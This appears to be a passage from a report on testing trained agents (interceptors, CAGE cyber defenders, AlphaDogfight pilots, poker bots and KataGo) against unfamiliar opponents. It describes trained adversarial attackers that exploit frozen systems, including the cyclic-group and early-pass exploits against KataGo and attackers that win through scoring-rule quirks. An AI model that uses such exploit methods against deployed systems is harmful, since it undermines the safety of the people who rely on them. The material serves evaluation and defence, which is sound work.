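A system can also have a small gap and still perform badly. An interceptor that stops 30% of every opponent's attacks has no gap. The score against held-out opponents is usually an average, so it can be high even when one opponent in ten gets through every time. Testers should publish the result for each opponent alongside the average.

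### Cross-play

A cross-play matrix extends the comparison to several development efforts. Suppose three groups of engineers start from the same interceptor and each patches it for a year against its own red team. At the end, every interceptor meets every red team. In this invented example, the entries are the percentage of attacks stopped:

| | Red team 1 | Red team 2 | Red team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
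| Interceptor 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Interceptor 2 | 55 | 85 | 65 |
| Interceptor 3 | 60 | 50 | 95 |

The diagonal holds the results against familiar opponents, with an average of 90. The other six entries average about 57. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, who call such a table a joint policy correlation matrix, turn it into a single number:

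loss = (D̄ − Ō) ÷ D̄

where D̄ is the average on the diagonal and Ō the average off it. Here the loss is (90 − 57) ÷ 90, or about 37%. Because each red team is familiar to one interceptor and strange to the other two, an unusually strong red team does not produce a loss by itself, as it could with a single held-out team.

Lanctot and colleagues tried the measure on pairs of software agents that learned together. In laser tag, each agent saw only the area around it and scored a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.4 points between them and mixed pairs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller part of the map, the losses were 63% and 72%. In two other games,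 one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, the loss was 2% or less. The researchers presume that changing partners mattered little in those games because the agents did not need to coordinate.

These figures add both players' points, so they measure how well two agents fit each other rather than how easily one beats the other. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the sum would always be zero. A test programme should use only the interceptor's score, which the paper's general version of the measure allows.

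The main drawback of cross-play is cost, since the programme pays for several development efforts to learn about one. Cross-play also cannot reveal a weakness that all the interceptors share. If range rules stop every red team from attacking from two sides at once, the matrix may show excellent results even though all three interceptors are vulnerable to that attack.

### Exploitability and the trained attacker

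Held-out opponents fight in their own way, whether or not it suits the system's weaknesses. Exploitability describes what happens when an opponent prepares for this particular system. With the red team as the reference, it is

E = S(R) − min S(r)

where the minimum covers every possible opponent r. If A, B, C and D were the only tactics available, version 3 of the interceptor would have an exploitability of 0.95 − 0.30, or 65 points, compared with 10 points for version 0. In game theory the usual reference is the game's value, which is the result a perfect player can guarantee against anyone.

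Nobody can try every possible opponent in a realistic contest. According to Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, an exact calculation is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, and hopeless for Go, which has about 10^170. They suggest training an attacker instead. Testers freeze the system, give an untrained agent a reward for beating it, and let the agent practise by reinforcement learning. Since the frozen system always follows the same policy, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. If the trained attacker finally gets past the interceptor on 60% of attacks, then S(attacker) is 40%, and

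S(R) − S(attacker) ≤ E

The result is a lower bound, because a better attacker may exist that training did not find. In two small card and dice games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the most an attacker could win, their trained attackers found between 86% and almost 100% of that amount. In a larger poker game, they compared their attacker with an older method that uses hand-written knowledge of poker. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% of the possible winnings and the older method found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the trained attacker found 69% and the older method found 99%. It therefore makes sense to test the same frozen system against several kinds of attacker.

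The attacker may also find no weaknesses even when there are many. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and attacked copies saved at different stages. The attacker learned to beat an early copy but none of the later ones. The researchers suspect it never won a game against the later copies by chance, so it never received a reward to learn from. Yet the chess program was not very strong. It could beat Stockfish, a widely used chess engine, at level 5 but no higher, so a tester could have downloaded an opponent it could not beat. A failed attack on the interceptor may likewise not mean that the interceptor is robust, especially if the attacker began with no knowledge of how to fly.

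Sometimes the attacker wins in a way that wouldn't count outside the test. Against a Go program, the same method learned to win almost every time by exploiting the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the program the win. An attacker trained in a drone simulator could similarly find a flaw in the simulated radar. Pilots should fly any attack found in simulation before the engineers patch against it.

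A very strong opponent can miss weaknesses that an opponent trained to exploit the system would find. Timbers and colleagues trained a simple learning agent in a small poker game and matched it with a near-perfect player, which won only about 30% of what an opponent built to exploit the agent could have won. A perfect player avoids being exploited but doesn't try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the perfect strategy is to choose at random, which only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

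Poker programs also show how much match results and exploitability can differ. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined entrants to an annual computer poker competition. The top three programs in 2016 finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (a big blind is a compulsory bet). Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones with an attacker that looked only one move ahead, and it won several big blinds per hand. A player who folded every hand would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so all four programs were more exploitable than one that always folded. The programs had similar designs and had been playing each other, and none was built to look for the others' weaknesses.

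Both kinds of attacker could query the frozen system to learn what it would do with each possible hand. An enemy who only watches the interceptor from a distance cannot do this, though one who captures an interceptor may come closer. Testers should therefore state what the attacker knew and how often it could practise.

### The effort an attacker needs

Exploitability alone treats some very different systems as equals. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both lose every game to their worst opponent, so their exploitability is the same. The difference is in how hard that opponent is to find. If w(n) is a fresh attacker's success rate after n practice engagements, testers can report

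N(x) = the smallest n for which w(n) ≥ x

For example, N(0.5) is the amount of practice the attacker needs to get through half the time. In the Go experiment, the attacker still found a way to win when the program had more time to think, but the search took significantly longer.

A higher N after a patch is a good sign, provided the attacker is the same. An attacker that learns faster or starts with a library of known attacks can cut N sharply without any change in the interceptor. Training also involves luck, so one attempt is not enough, and the lowest N from several attempts is the safest to plan on. N also does not measure the effort every enemy needs, because once one group has found an attack after a million simulated flights, another may be able to copy it from a video.

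When a search fails, the reported result should include the resources the search used. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods that build up a population of opponents, cites the idea of a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, one that nobody managed to refute with the resources available. For the interceptor, the equivalent result would be that none of ten attackers, each with 100,000 simulated flights and no access to the software, got through more than 20% of the time. A sponsor can then ask whether the enemy has more resources or access than those attackers had.

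### Retests against old opponents

A retest shows whether the system has lost something it could once do. For an old opponent r, the loss is

F(r) = best earlier score against r − current score against r

In the payoff matrix, version 0 stops 50% of attacks with tactic C and version 3 stops 35%, so F is 15 points. Developers who had kept a few scripted C attacks would have noticed the decline by version 1. The hall of fame in coevolution serves the same purpose.

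Retests are easy to run when the old opponents are scripts or frozen agents. They are harder to repeat with human pilots, who leave, learn new habits and forget old ones. An archive also contains only attacks that somebody has already flown. If the engineers patched against every attack in it, a perfect retest shows that the old patches still hold, but an attack outside the archive may still succeed.

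### Why a single Elo rating hides the problem

Developers who have results against many opponents may want to condense them into an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. Each competitor has one number, and the expected score of X against Y is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X) ÷ 400))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so it cannot represent a loop. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between any two of them, although the result is certain.

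The rating also depends on who is in the pool and how often they play. Suppose, for simplicity, that all four tactics have the same rating. If the red team uses each tactic equally often, version 3 of the interceptor rates about 9 points higher than version 0. If it uses A on nine sorties in ten and divides the rest among B, C and D, the gap is about 336 points. The interceptors are the same in both cases, and neither rating shows that version 3 loses 70% of its engagements against D. Timbers and colleagues make the same criticism of rankings from head-to-head matches, and Lisý and Bowling add that a detail of the rules, such as a cap on winnings, can substantially alter a tournament's results. Testers can avoid the problem by publishing the whole matrix, or at least the worst entry in each row.

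### An invisible collapse in "Territory Paint Wars"

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes an agent that became much worse at a game while its usual score stayed level. Two agents, Pink and Green, move around a board of 100 tiles and paint each tile they stand on. An agent can also spend a turn locking its tile so the opponent can't repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. Both agents learned at the same time by playing each other, and Singh occasionally tested Pink against an opponent that moved at random.

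After 8,000 games, Pink beat the random opponent 73.5% of the time. After 12,000 games it won only 21.6%, although an agent that moved at random would have won about half. During this decline, Pink still won about 50% of its games against Green because the two were adapting to each other at the same pace. Singh found the decline only by testing Pink against an opponent outside that pair.

In a variant where Singh left the agents' inputs unscaled, Pink's recent win rate against Green reached 97 to 100%, but its final win rate against the random opponent was 12.6%. The developers of a military system might see something closer to this, with an excellent score in their own tests and a very poor one elsewhere.

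Singh then replaced Green with the random opponent in 20% of the training games. Across ten training runs with different seeds, the win rate against the random opponent after 12,000 games averaged 77.1% and ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. Even the worst run did far better than the agent that had collapsed.

This small experiment used one game and one learning algorithm, and the 21.6% appears to come from a single training run. The 77.1% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the random opponent was no longer held out once Singh had added it to the training. The result shows that practice against an opponent preserves the ability to beat it. Nobody tested the improved agents against a third kind of player. Singh's explanation of the collapse, that the two agents settled into a narrow Nash equilibrium, cannot be right as stated. In an evenly balanced game where one side's win is the other's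 loss, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every opponent, and Pink was losing almost four games in five to random moves. More likely, the agents had fitted themselves to each other without coming close to an equilibrium.

Even so, the warning about monitoring holds, because one clear case is enough to show that a system can keep a steady score against its training partner while its performance against other opponents collapses. The check that exposed this used a random opponent, which takes almost no effort to build. A system that begins to lose to a random opponent has a serious fault, whatever the cause.

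### Counting opponents instead of engagements

If five pilots fly 200 sorties each, the report on the 1,000 engagements will contain a lot of evidence about those five pilots but little about new opponents. The Kaggle competition with 4,000 recordings from seven people had the same weakness.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters like this. Suppose k opponents fly m engagements each, and ρ is the within-opponent correlation, meaning the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between opponents. For estimating the average score over all such opponents, the data are worth about

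n = k·m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent engagements. If ρ is zero, every opponent is equally difficult and all the engagements count in full. If ρ is 1, the first engagement with an opponent settles all the others and the rest add nothing. A value of 0.3 is an assumption here, not a measurement from a test range. With an average score of 70%, it would mean that the interceptor's true scores against individual opponents typically differ from the average by about 25 points, which is plausible if the opponents have different styles.

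With ρ = 0.3, the value of about 1,000 engagements depends heavily on how many opponents share them:

| Opponents | Engagements with each | Equivalent independent engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 200 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 |

Ten opponents with 100 engagements each give about as much information as 33 independent engagements. With an average score of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, compared with 3 points if an analyst wrongly treats all 1,000 as independent. Flying more sorties with the same ten opponents barely helps, because n cannot rise above k ÷ ρ, which is also about 33, however large m becomes. Ten pilots from one training course give less information than ten from different courses, because pilots from the same course resemble each other.

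A perfect record leaves more doubt than one might expect. Suppose that a share u of all possible opponents would beat the interceptor, and that testers draw k opponents at random and fly enough engagements to be sure who wins. The chance that the interceptor beats all of them is

(1 − u)^k

With ten opponents and u = 0.26, the chance is about 5%. So even after ten wins out of ten, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 26% of opponents would beat the interceptor. The general limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/k):

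| Opponents drawn and beaten | Share of opponents who might still win |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few programmes could afford 59 human red teams, let alone 299. Software opponents are much cheaper, but 299 copies of one agent trained with different seeds may behave so similarly that they count as only a few distinct opponents.

All these calculations assume that testers draw opponents at random from the population that matters. No list of that population exists, and a real enemy chooses tactics to suit the system rather than at random. If only 1% of possible opponents could beat the interceptor, a random opponent would rarely succeed, but an enemy with enough time and a good simulator might find one of the few that do. Testing against random held-out opponents can give a rough estimate of how common such attacks are, and training an attacker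 gives some idea of how long it would take to find one.

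## Results when cyber-defence, air-combat and robot agents met unfamiliar opponents

The clearest measurements of how trained agents handle unfamiliar opponents come from computer-network defence. The attackers in this research are usually scripts, so researchers can train one defender against each script, then test it against the others hundreds of times. Air combat and robotics have produced fewer measurements, and the best-known contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, was not designed to provide them.

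### The CAGE network and its two attackers

Much of the cyber-defence research uses the CAGE Challenges, public competitions in which teams submit software agents to defend a simulated network. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the agent that won the first challenge. The network has nine user computers and four servers, divided into three subnets. The attacker starts with control of one user computer, and the defender can never remove that foothold. From there, the attacker tries to reach the operational server and disrupt its services.

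The two sides take turns. The attacker can scan for computers and open ports, break into a computer through a vulnerable service, raise its access to administrator level, or disrupt the operational server once it controls that server. The defender can inspect a computer, stop malicious processes, restore the computer to a clean state or set up a decoy. The defender sees only four bits about each computer, which record whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the computer and what level of access the attacker seems to have.

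The challenge supplies two active attackers, both scripts with the same goal. B-line has the network layout in advance and takes an almost perfect route to the operational server. Meander does not, so it scans for vulnerable computers and spreads gradually from one subnet to the next.

The defender's score is

score = −0.1·U − V − 10·D − R

where U is the number of turns the attacker spends with administrator access to user computers, added up over all of them, and V is the same total for servers. D is the number of turns of disruption at the operational server, and R is the number of times the defender restores a computer. A perfect score is 0. If the attacker holds one user computer for 20 turns and one server for five, and the defender restores two computers, the score is −2 − 5 − 2 = −9. A single turn of disruption would take it to −19.

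### Defenders that trained against the wrong attacker

Foley and Highnam trained one defender only against B-line and another only against Meander, in 100-turn games, until their scores stopped improving. They then tested both defenders against both attackers. They also trained a third agent, a selector, to choose which defender acts on each turn, and compared it with choosing between the defenders at random.

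| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Selector | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Random choice of specialist | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each specialist lost more than five times as many points to the attacker it had not met as to the one it had trained against. The experiment covers every pairing, like a small cross-play matrix. Meander and B-line each did the most damage to the defender trained against the other, which rules out one attacker being harder to stop as the explanation.

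A likely reason is that defenders learn different habits from the two attackers. A defender can stop B-line by guarding the few computers on its direct route, so it gets little practice at clearing an intruder out of the rest of the network. Meander spreads more widely but slowly, so a defender trained against it has little need to act fast. Foley and Highnam do not test this explanation.

The researchers don't report how much scores varied between training runs. In the official evaluation, the selector scored −8.09 and −4.58 over 100 turns, within three points of its scores in the table. This gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between evaluations, but not of how much they would vary if the researchers retrained the agents. The specialists' gaps of 50 and 31 points are far larger than these differences.

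Foley and Highnam give no scores for an untrained defender, so the experiment cannot show which of the two forms of opponent overfitting occurred. Training also happened in one continuous run, whereas a military programme would patch its system between rounds of attack.

The selector averaged −8.43, almost as good as the −8.41 of a version that Foley and Highnam told which attacker it faced. But the selector had trained against both attackers, and the only other one in the test was a script that does nothing and gives every careful defender a score of 0, so the winning entry never faced an unfamiliar active attacker. Against one, the selector would have had to choose between two specialists that had never faced it either. A poor choice can lower the score substantially. A version that chose between the specialists at random averaged −37.6, which is worse than using the Meander specialist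 every time.

Foley and Highnam also suggest that a more general attacker trains a more general defender. The Meander specialist averaged −22.79 over both attackers, compared with −35.93 for the B-line specialist. The suggestion is plausible because an attacker that wanders creates more varied situations, but two attackers are too few to establish it.

### A defender built for changing networks

Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, tried to build a defender that could cope with unfamiliar networks as well as unfamiliar attackers. They used the second CAGE Challenge, which also has 13 computers and the same two attackers. Their defender reads the state of the network as a graph, with points for computers and subnets and lines for the connections between them, whereas most defenders read it as a list of numbers in a fixed order. They trained it on many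 randomly generated networks.

In one experiment, a defender trained only against the Meander attacker scored −15.93 against the B-line attacker, and one trained only against B-line scored −20.76 against Meander. These scores look much better than Foley and Highnam's −38.52 and −61.05.

However, Ramamurthy and Dhir don't give this model's score against the attacker it trained on, so nobody can calculate its generalisation gap. The closest comparison in their paper is a pair of conventional defenders that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and each trained against one of the attackers. They scored −13.23 against B-line and −16.28 against Meander. If those scores are fair stand-ins for the missing ones, the graph-based defender did only about three to five points worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

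Another result in the paper casts doubt on that comparison. A different version of the graph-based defender, trained against both attackers, scored −20.49 against Meander but −41.78 against B-line. That is far worse than the −20.76 scored against B-line by the version that had not trained against that attacker. Design and training differences evidently matter at least as much here as familiarity. The −20.76 also has a standard deviation of 14.52, compared with 3.82 for the conventional defender against Meander, so the defender facing an unfamiliar attacker was much less consistent from game to game.

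Ramamurthy and Dhir's paper contains a second test against an unfamiliar attacker, although they do not present it as one. They compare their defender with seven agents from an earlier project by Nyberg and Johnson, which also read the network as a graph and which, they say, trained only against Meander. Six of the seven lost two to three times as many points to B-line as to Meander. The agent meant for a network of 13 computers, for example, scored −31.70 against Meander and −99.20 against B-line. The seventh did slightly better against B-line, but its scores varied enormously. Since the conventional defenders found B-line no harder than Meander, the most natural explanation is that these six had overfitted to Meander and that reading the network as a graph did not prevent it.

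Defenders can also overfit to fixed parts of a test other than the attackers. Ramamurthy and Dhir kept the same attackers and network but shuffled the order in which the conventional defenders received information about the computers. A human analyst would hardly notice this change, but their scores fell from −13.23 to −699.13 against B-line and from −16.28 to −520.54 against Meander. The defenders had learned which position in the list to react to, but nothing about the computer it described. The graph-based defender's scores did not change, because a graph does not list the computers in any order.

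This is much more damage than either attacker did to a defender that had never faced that attacker. A programme that brings in a new red team but keeps the same range, network and data format may therefore miss a worse weakness than the one it is testing for.

Ramamurthy and Dhir also ran their defender on a network of 1,000 computers, where it scored −2.40 against Meander, better than on smaller networks. They attribute this to the attacker, since it is difficult to design a good one for a large network. Even B-line, which is given the route to the operational server, disrupted it only 23 times in 50 games of 100 turns each. A high score against a weak opponent can therefore be misleading even if the defender has not overfitted.

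### Attackers with new targets

A more recent experiment had mixed results. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether a defender can change its priorities without retraining. They extended the second CAGE network to 16 computers, including a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server that hold or control sensitive services. The defender's ordinary score ignores these three servers. They then built new versions of the attackers with different targets and ran games of 200 turns.

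The paper describes the training attacker in one place as a version of Meander that targets the three new servers, and in another as a mixture that also targets the operational server. Under either description, the defenders had never faced any version of B-line. The table compares a conventional defender, averaged over five training runs, with one that only watches.

| Attacker | Watching only | Trained defender |
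|---|---|---|
| Meander, targeting the new servers | −3,199 | −588 |
| Meander, targeting the operational server | −3,938 | −729 |
| Three versions of B-line, targeting the new servers | about −4,040 | −295 to −317 |

The trained defender lost fewer points to the unfamiliar attackers than to the others, even though those attackers did the most harm to a defender that only watched. So an unfamiliar opponent is not always more dangerous. A defender that has learned to handle an attacker that wanders across the network may already be able to handle one that takes a direct route, although Foley and Highnam found the opposite.

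However, the score leaves out damage to the servers that B-line was attacking. Mujtaba and colleagues measured that damage separately, on a scale where 0 means none. Against the three versions of B-line, the trained defender allowed damage of 0.63 to 0.83, barely less than the 0.65 to 0.85 allowed by the defender that only watched. The trained defender protected the servers no better against the version of Meander that targeted them, so the fault lies in what the score rewards, not in overfitting to an opponent. A test programme could easily confuse the two problems, since in both cases the defender scores well despite a serious weakness.

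Other defenders received a bonus during training for protecting the new servers. The one trained to protect all three kept damage to 0.01 against Meander and 0.00 against the version of B-line built to attack the same servers, so its skill carried over completely. Enlarging the network did much more harm than changing the attacker. When the researchers trained the defender afresh on a network of 46 computers, three times the original size, damage rose to 0.48 against Meander and 0.53 against B-line.

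Mujtaba and colleagues report one case as a failure against an unseen attacker. Against the version of Meander that targets the operational server, the defender with the bonus for all three servers scored −955, worse than the ordinary defender's −729. But it also did worse against the version that targets the new servers, scoring −1,146 to the ordinary defender's −588. Because it did worse against both, the more likely cause is that protecting three extra servers left it fewer turns for everything else.

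Specialists nevertheless expect fixed attackers to produce brittle defenders. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 25 experts from universities, industry and government. They write that cyber-defence simulators have so far converged on one or more attackers with fixed strategies. They accept that such attackers are useful early on, because a predictable opponent makes faults easier to trace, but warn that defenders trained only against them are likely to fail to generalise. They recommend attackers that act partly at random, switch strategy and adapt. These views are expert judgement rather than new measurements, and they aren't wholly independent of the earlier result because Foley also co-wrote the paper.

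The CAGE experiments are good evidence that opponent overfitting can be severe, but they are a poor basis for a general estimate of its size. When a defender meets an unfamiliar attacker, its score drops by anywhere from nothing to more than 50 points, depending on its design, what it trained on and what the score measures. Almost all of the evidence also comes from variations on two attack scripts.

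### The AlphaDogfight Trials as a test cycle

The AlphaDogfight Trials were closer to how a military programme develops a system, with several rounds of testing and time for repairs between them. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held them in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn to fly an F-16 fighter in a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between two aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and the government's opponents. Eight teams took part, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin.

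APL's opponents ranged from trivial to strong. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. "Rosie" changed height and speed slightly at set times. To imitate a novice pilot, the scripted "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and chose a prepared response. Such an agent might brake sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy would overshoot. "AlphaMav0" had learned through self-play, without human input, and represented an expert.

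APL gave its opponents to the teams before the first event so that they could train against them, and kept updating them afterwards. In the terms used for test programmes, these were development opponents. The later events added others:

| Date | Event | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Trial 1 | APL's agents |
| January 2020 | Trial 2 | APL's agents |
| May 2020 | Trial 2.5 | Rival teams' agents |
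| August 2020 | Trial 3, day 1 | APL's agents |
| August 2020 | Trial 3, day 2 | Rival teams' agents |
| August 2020 | Trial 3, day 3 | The best rivals, then a human pilot |

The organisers added the May event when the pandemic extended the programme, which gave the teams an extra chance to face each other's agents three months before the final.

To guard against overfitting, APL's engineers trained each new version of their own agents against a library of earlier versions, matching it more often with the stronger ones. A new version joined the library once it won often enough. DeMay and colleagues write that an agent needs varied opponents of similar skill to avoid overfitting and keep improving. The library resembles the hall of fame used in coevolution and has the same limitation, which is that all its opponents come from the same training process.

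Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe Lockheed Martin's agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The agent has two layers. The lower layer contains three policies, each trained separately with its own reward to excel in particular situations. The upper layer selects which policy flies the aircraft at a given moment. The design resembles Foley and Highnam's, but its policies specialise by situation and not by opponent, so the selector doesn't have to identify the opponent. Pope and colleagues say that they wanted an agent that could fight different opponents, and that one advantage of layered designs in general is that they avoid excessive specialisation.

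On the last day, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI, a small company, by 13 kills to 2 over 20 fights. Heron Systems, another small company, beat Aurora by 17 to 2, then won the final against Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success largely to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

Heron's agent next fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, he fought the agent five times from neutral starting positions at different heights and lost every time. In the early fights, the agent shot him down quickly as the two aircraft first passed each other. In the fifth, he abandoned standard F-16 tactics for hard manoeuvres out of the plane of the fight. He survived the first passes and lasted longer before losing.

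### What the dogfights reveal about overfitting

Heron's agent defeated rival agents from teams that had every reason to try something different, and then a human expert, so it certainly had not learned only to beat APL's opponents. An agent as narrow as Foley and Highnam's specialists would probably have lost at some point.

Yet none of these opponents was fully held out. The teams had already met one another's agents in May. Pope and colleagues report practice fights against expert human pilots during the programme, so Banger was a new opponent but not an entirely new kind. DeMay and colleagues don't publish each agent's scores against each APL opponent from trial to trial. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether the months of updates made any agent weaker against an opponent it used to beat.

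The results against humans are also too coarse to separate good agents from better ones. Like Heron's agent, Lockheed Martin's had a 5–0 record against human experts, having beaten a weapons-course graduate, but it then lost to Heron's by 16 to 4. Five fights is also a very small sample. An agent that wins only 55% of its fights against a given pilot will still win all five in about one five-fight match in 20.

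Banger's fifth fight is the most interesting for a test programme because it shows how a search for a counter-tactic begins. After four quick losses, he changed one thing and lasted longer. Nobody knows whether he would have found a winning tactic with more time. He had a few minutes, while the players who learned to beat OpenAI Five consistently needed several days of open access. The obvious follow-up would have been to freeze Heron's agent and let a group of pilots fight it for a week, recording how many attempts they needed for a first win and whether the winning tactic worked again.

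The simulator's rules may have favoured the agent as well. Nobody fired a simulated bullet. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a narrow cone in front of the opponent's nose. For a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

so it rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. Anyone who could point the nose precisely during a head-on pass would do very well under this rule. The agents also received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor errors, and could act 50 times per second.

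Sources disagree about how unequal this made the contest. In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), four US Air Force officers, Browne, Harp and colleagues, object that the agent had perfect information and the pilot did not. DeMay and colleagues say that APL designed the headset display to give the pilot matching information, including the opponent's distance, relative height and rate of closure. But the pilot still had to read the display and then move a stick, and DeMay and colleagues themselves list perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials. The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence of fast, accurate flying under those rules, but much weaker evidence that the agent could cope with an enemy who hides or deceives, because no opponent in the simulator could do either.

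### Robot air hockey and drone interception

The reversal was sharper in an air-hockey experiment, where a robot-control agent trained only against a baseline program reportedly beat it by 14.5 to 0.1 on average, then lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained through self-play. A developer who had tested the agent only against the baseline would have had no reason to expect that loss.

The reversal alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the self-play agent may have been a much better player. A more useful test would match the agent trained against the baseline with opponents that are no stronger than the baseline but play in a different style. If it lost to them too, it had learned the baseline's habits more than general air hockey skills.

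A 2026 study of drone interception reports failures when the opposing drones flew erratically or hovered. Erratic flight is hard for any pursuer, so those failures are not surprising. But a hovering drone ought to be an easy target, and an interceptor that misses one has probably come to rely on something about the way its training opponents moved. The defenders in the attacker-defender board game failed in a similar way when they faced an attacker that was easier to beat than the one they had trained against.

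### From simulators to real networks and aircraft

None of these studies follows a fielded weapon through repeated rounds of attack and patching. The cyber-defence and AlphaDogfight results come from simulators, where the designers decide what an attacker can do and what a defender can see. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent may learn quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. This overfitting to the simulator can occur even if the opponents are varied.

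Hicks and colleagues criticise several common shortcuts that the CAGE network shares. The two sides take turns, although real attackers and defenders act at the same time and their actions take different lengths of time. The defender receives a few bits of tidy data about each computer, but a real one must work from logs and alerts that may be wrong. Hicks and colleagues call observations "magic" when they contain facts that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a reliable list of which computers an attacker controls. They also say that research in this field often fails to analyse how much results vary, and recommend several independent training runs with different seeds. By that standard, Mujtaba and colleagues' figures, from five training runs, are more trustworthy than Foley and Highnam's.

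These shortcuts could bias the results in either direction. A real attacker has far more options than B-line or Meander, so a defender fitted to either script might do even worse on a real network than in the tests. But real networks are also noisy, and training amid that noise might make it harder for a defender to overfit to one attacker's exact behaviour.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory supported a family of simulators of increasing realism, partly to train a defender in one, PrimAITE, and transfer it out of simulation to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and real hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success but took significant engineering effort. The result is encouraging for transfer to more realistic environments, but a defender that works on real hardware can still fail against an unfamiliar attacker.

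Air combat has followed a similar path. The AlphaDogfight Trials were a preliminary to a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-sized aircraft. Pope and colleagues say that the programme culminated in a full-scale live flight exercise. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16. Live flight can expose errors in the simulated aerodynamics and problems with real sensors. Browne and colleagues name three fundamental problems for autonomous combat aircraft: perception, data and vulnerability to an adversary's attacks. They argue that these aircraft struggle outside their training data and that no air force can collect the right data before a war begins, because intelligence about an enemy is always incomplete. If they are right, an agent will first meet a truly unfamiliar opponent in war. A flight test can provide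 such an opponent earlier only if the opposing pilots are free to use tactics that the agent's developers have not seen.

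## What nine rounds of attack and repair did to a Go program

Researchers repeatedly attacked and repaired KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They kept every version and then played the versions against one another. None of the studies above followed this kind of cycle from start to finish.

### Why Go is a useful test case

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules never change, both sides see everything, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Researchers can copy any version of the program and replay it against any attacker hundreds of times. Military testers have none of these advantages. If opponent overfitting shows up in Go, poor sensors or patchy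 records can't be the cause.

KataGo learned through self-play and is far stronger than any human, so general weakness at Go doesn't explain its losses. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The late-2023 version needs only about 64 visits per move to outplay the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Visit counts below are for KataGo as the defender, so a higher count means a stronger defender.

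### An attacker that amateurs can beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a separate program to beat it. The attacker could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the result, but it could not see the network's internal settings. It began with random moves, trained against old and weak versions of KataGo, and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

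A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

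The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but its network misjudges the ring as safe. The program typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. At 4,096 visits, this attacker beat KataGo in 97% of games. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games.

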